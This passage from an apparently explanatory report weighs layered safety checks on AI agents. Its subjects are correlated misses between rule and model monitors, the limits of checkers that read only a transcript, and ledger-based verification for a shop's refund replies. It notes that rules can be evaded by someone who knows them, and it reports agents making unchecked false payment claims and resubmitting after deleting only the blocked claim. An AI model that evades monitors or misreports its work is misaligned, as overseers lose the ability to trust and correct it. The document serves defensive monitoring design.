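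The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those two collections, but 53% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently. On dangerous shell commands from another team's benchmark, the failures of the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

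None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checkers, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The study also measures overlap between checkers, not between an acting model and its checker, because people or models wrote the actions as test cases.

Handschuh and colleagues report a case in which two layers did better together than independence would predict. They took the figures from a hackathon team's files without rerunning anything. The team had built an agent that decides whether to pay invoices. Of 600 invoices that the agent should not have paid, a small language model alone would have let through 337, and a set of code checks alone would have let through 174. If the errors were independent, about 98 invoices would have got past both layers, but only 29 did. The two layers seem to have tended to fail on different invoices, which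 is when the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is negative.

Layers that rarely miss the same case may also rarely raise the same false alarm. On 246 harmless actions, Yang's rules raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. With so little overlap, a system that lets any layer block an action raises nearly as many false alarms as its layers do in total. In a later test of the invoice agent, with more checks added, the combined system paid none of 300 bad invoices but held up 7 of 200 legitimate ones, compared with 2 for the model alone.

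A fixed list of forbidden words would be a poor way to enforce the refund rule, because the acting model may already be avoiding those words. Fixed rules that check something other than wording are more promising.

### Counting the cases that go to a person

Each of Yang's checkers could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the other judges for 2 to 17 each, and the rules for 3. Yang scored everything twice, counting these verdicts once as caught and once as missed.

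| Result | Escalations count as caught | Escalations count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Error correlation between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 catches after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Layer count for GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

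Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, though several changed in degree rather than direction. Each time, counting escalations as caught had made GPT-5.5 look better. When escalations were no longer counted this way, GPT-5.5 went from by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one, and its apparent advantage as a judge from another developer roughly halved.

Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which scoring is right. A person who examines the action properly may stop it. If nobody is there to review it, the escalation adds protection only if the software holds the action.

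Suppose the shop's checker can send drafts to staff. Of the 50 promises, it blocks 28, sends 12 to staff and passes 10. Its miss rate is 20% if the shop counts the 12 as caught and 44% if it counts them as missed. If staff overlook 3 of the 12, customers receive 13 promises, or 26%. The shop should record blocked, escalated and passed drafts separately, and count leaks only after staff have decided. It should track acceptable drafts the same way, because sending one to staff delays the reply even if staff approve it.

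### Violations that the text doesn't show

Suppose the assistant writes, "Our returns team approved your refund yesterday." If staff did approve it, the shop has no reason to block the answer. If they didn't, the assistant has committed the shop to a payment. A checker that reads only the conversation can't distinguish the two cases, whatever model it uses, because the sentence is the same in both.

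Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit on how well any checker can do from one transcript:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the checker blocks and the share of clean cases that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of violations differ from those of clean cases. It is 0 if violations and clean cases look alike and 1 if no transcript could belong to both. If 40% of violations are plainly visible in the transcript and the rest look exactly like clean cases, TV is 0.4 and no checker can exceed 70% balanced accuracy.

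Xu tested this on a violation that can be detected only by comparing two runs. In a simulated service that stores data for several customers, a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant states one. The detail belongs to the user in a clean case and to another customer in a leak. Xu drew both values at random from the same short list, so the transcript doesn't show which case occurred. One can expose a leak by repeating the request after changing the other customer's data. If the assistant's answer changes, it must have depended on that data.

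The table gives the models' average balanced accuracy, with and without an explicit rule telling them what to compare.

| What the checker had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run of the request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from storage | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to simulate the second run. The simulated value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just seen. More reasoning about the same transcript would not have produced the real value, because the transcript did not contain it.

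Giving the models the correct value was not enough either. Without an instruction to compare it, they averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less instruction. But the limit on a single transcript applies to any model.

A comparison also detects only differences in the details it checks. When the assistant's answers included a second detail that could leak, a rule that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of the leaks in the second detail and flagged 0.9% of clean cases. A rule that flagged any difference between the runs caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases. Similarly, if the shop compares drafts only with its record of refunds, it will miss an invented discount.

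### When both layers read the same evidence

A checker can have evidence beyond the draft and still rely on the same source as the acting model. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an assistant answered questions from a tool's output, and a second model checked the answers against the same output. The study used 40 outputs that omitted a disclosure and 40 that included it. In one case, the tool reported finding 20 documents from 1920, the user asked how many the archive held, and the checker wrongly accepted the assistant's answer. When checkers received the fuller outputs, they reversed most of their verdicts, though the effect was weaker in one group of cases.

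*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied payment approvals and found that checkers consulting separate records add more protection than extra checkers reading the same record.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed rules and a model checker on agents that write to medical records. Six agents worked through 48 invented cases in which they had to record, for example, whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a serious finding. Most cases also had a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Each agent ran the cases once with basic permission checks, once with eleven added rules, and once with the rules and a model checker, for a total of 1,638 runs.

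The rules compared the agent's entries with the records. If the agent claimed that somebody had communicated a finding, the system had to contain a matching event. The model checker, Gemma-4-31B, read the proposed entry and all the documents available to the agent, and judged whether the documents supported the entry. The main measure was the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care.

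| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error | Change from the previous row (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 19.4% | |
| Added rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Added rules and model checker | 13.2% | −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7) |

Averaged over the six agents, adding the checker to the rules reduced serious errors. But Eminovic and colleagues had planned to analyse each agent separately, and they describe the average as exploratory. In the planned analysis, the estimated effect ranged from −1.0 to −7.3 points, and every agent's interval included zero. With only 48 cases, each agent's result was too uncertain to show an effect of this size. The checker probably helped by a few points, but the study can't show which agents benefited.

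Even with both layers, 17.4% of runs with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the document, and 58% of their seriously wrong statements cited it as the source. The checker had read it too, so shared evidence could plausibly explain why these errors got through. However, the checker lowered the error rate by 4.2 points with a misleading document and by 3.2 points without one, so the document didn't disable it.

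A larger checker from another developer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not further reduce serious errors for the two agents tested with it. The estimated change was +2.1 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 8.4. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come more from misleading content that looks well supported than from the checker's limited ability, but the interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement.

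About two thirds of all blocks were unnecessary, both with the rules alone and with the checker added. This didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed successfully, because agents could revise a blocked entry twice. However, of the 170 runs in which a layer correctly blocked something, 41 still ended with a serious error, for example because the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

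### Checking a draft against the refund ledger

If the shop keeps a ledger of every refund staff have approved, the ledger can show whether they approved the one for the cracked kettle. Neither the acting model's prompt nor a better checking model can show this.

The acting model may not check the facts itself. In a simulated marketplace, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents made false statements about payments even though they had a tool that could have checked them, and had often used it recently. Agents sent most emails containing factual claims without first checking those claims. The shop's software should therefore run the lookup automatically every time.

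The ledger must also take precedence over the conversation. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes programs to check agents' work, includes a test in which a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity. One checking program searched the dialogue for words such as "date of birth" and passed a run in which the customer gave those details but the agent never recorded a verification. The program from *Veritas* looked for the database record and rejected the run. *Veritas* does not let anything in the dialogue overturn the result when the database can show whether the agent met a requirement.

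For the shop, a language model could list every statement in the draft about money going to the customer, with the order and amount. Ordinary code would then look up each order in the ledger. If the draft says that staff have approved a refund, but the ledger shows no approval or a different amount, the code would block the draft. Statements that the ledger confirms would pass.

The confirmation should cover only what the ledger records. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lets a mechanical check confirm a claim only if the claim states exactly the fact tested, and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model. An approval in the ledger confirms "We approved your refund of £40" but not "You'll have it by Friday", since the ledger doesn't record when the bank will pay.

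The first step is the weak point because a language model still has to detect the statement. If it classifies "The money should be back by Friday" as small talk, the code never looks anything up. Finding any mention of money is easier than the original task of deciding what counts as a promise, but nobody seems to have measured how much that helps.

The shop could reduce its dependence on this step by letting the software write every sentence about a refund's status. The acting model would leave a marked gap in its draft, and the software would fill it from the ledger. The checker would then only need to look for mentions of money outside the inserted sentence. Handschuh and colleagues catalogue a similar arrangement, in which the model writes the words around a value and rules supply the value.

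### The choices in order

The five changes below are ordered roughly by how much work they take, not by benefit, so staff should read the promises that got through before choosing where to start. If most of them falsely say that somebody has approved a refund, the shop should start with the ledger.

The first change is to rewrite the rule, which is the obvious remedy if the leaked drafts offer store credit or something else the rule doesn't mention. The evidence that rephrasing an already complete rule helps is much weaker, as the tests of equivalent policy wordings showed. A broader rule will also flag more answers that are acceptable, such as an explanation of how refunds work. To test the new rule, the shop should give it to both layers, run them on requests that nobody used while rewriting it, and compare leaks and false alarms with those under the old rule. Handschuh and colleagues warn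 that a policy which exists only as sentences in a prompt can't be tested, but rerunning the checker on a fixed set of labelled drafts after every edit at least lets the shop see which verdicts changed.

If the checker works inside the original conversation, the next step is to move it to a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches more accurately there, though Song found little difference for planted errors. The move takes some extra computation and may make the checker stricter about acceptable answers as well as promises. In the comparison of the two arrangements described earlier, the change has worked if the model misses fewer promises without blocking noticeably more acceptable drafts. If it blocks more promises and more acceptable drafts, the shop should adjust the threshold for one arrangement until the false-alarm rates match, then compare the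 misses again.

Changing the checking model is the third priority. Given Yang's results and those in the previous section, accuracy on the shop's own promises is a better reason to choose a model than who developed it. False alarms are hard to predict from published tests. What was recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions in one of Yang's collections and 76 of the same 379 in another, apparently because Yang had presented them differently. The shop should therefore compare candidate models on its own drafts, then test the best one on new drafts.

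The shop should also record which model answers each request. When Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of these the model name in the response was the only sign of the change. If the name changes, the shop needs to repeat the test.

Fourth, the software can check drafts against the refund ledger. There is strong evidence that the right record helps with statements it can settle. In Xu's experiment, for example, models given the stored value and a comparison rule made no errors. The radiology rules, which also compared claims with records, had a smaller and less certain effect. Checking the ledger may remove some false alarms by confirming true statements about approved refunds that a text-only checker might block. It will add others if staff enter approved refunds late.

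Gaps in the records may be common. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a checker that compared 8,680 claims in customer-support replies with documents and tool records. It reported missing, incomplete or ambiguous customer-specific data for about 1,130 of them, or 13%, though its developers had tuned it to tolerate false alarms. The shop also has to decide what happens to claims that the ledger can't settle. In the radiology study, a rule that rejected every status claim without a defined check caused 63 of the rules' 125 unnecessary blocks.

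To test whether the ledger controls the verdict, staff can take a draft that says a refund has been approved and run it twice, changing only whether the ledger contains the approval. The system should pass the draft when the approval is there and block it when it isn't. Staff should repeat this with different phrasings, including vague ones, to find drafts in which the first step misses the statement. The shop also needs to count leaks on new requests, because this test doesn't cover promises that don't mention an approval.

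The last option is to send doubtful drafts to a person. This has the least direct evidence, because Yang had no data on reviewers and Handschuh and colleagues did not separately measure the effect of handing cases on. The difficulty is identifying the doubtful drafts. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using the model's own confidence, and Xu's results support this advice. When Xu let models answer "cannot verify" on cases that were impossible to decide, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Better signals would be a disagreement between two checkers, a claim missing from the ledger, or a checker that failed to return a verdict.

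Having staff review drafts takes up their time and delays answers. If 5% of drafts go to staff, they have 50 to read for every 1,000 risky requests, and most may be acceptable. To test whether the review helps, the shop can mix drafts with known labels into the queue, without telling staff which ones they are, and count how many of the promises staff stop and how many acceptable drafts they reject. It should repeat the test on a busy day, when staff are most likely to approve drafts without reading them closely.
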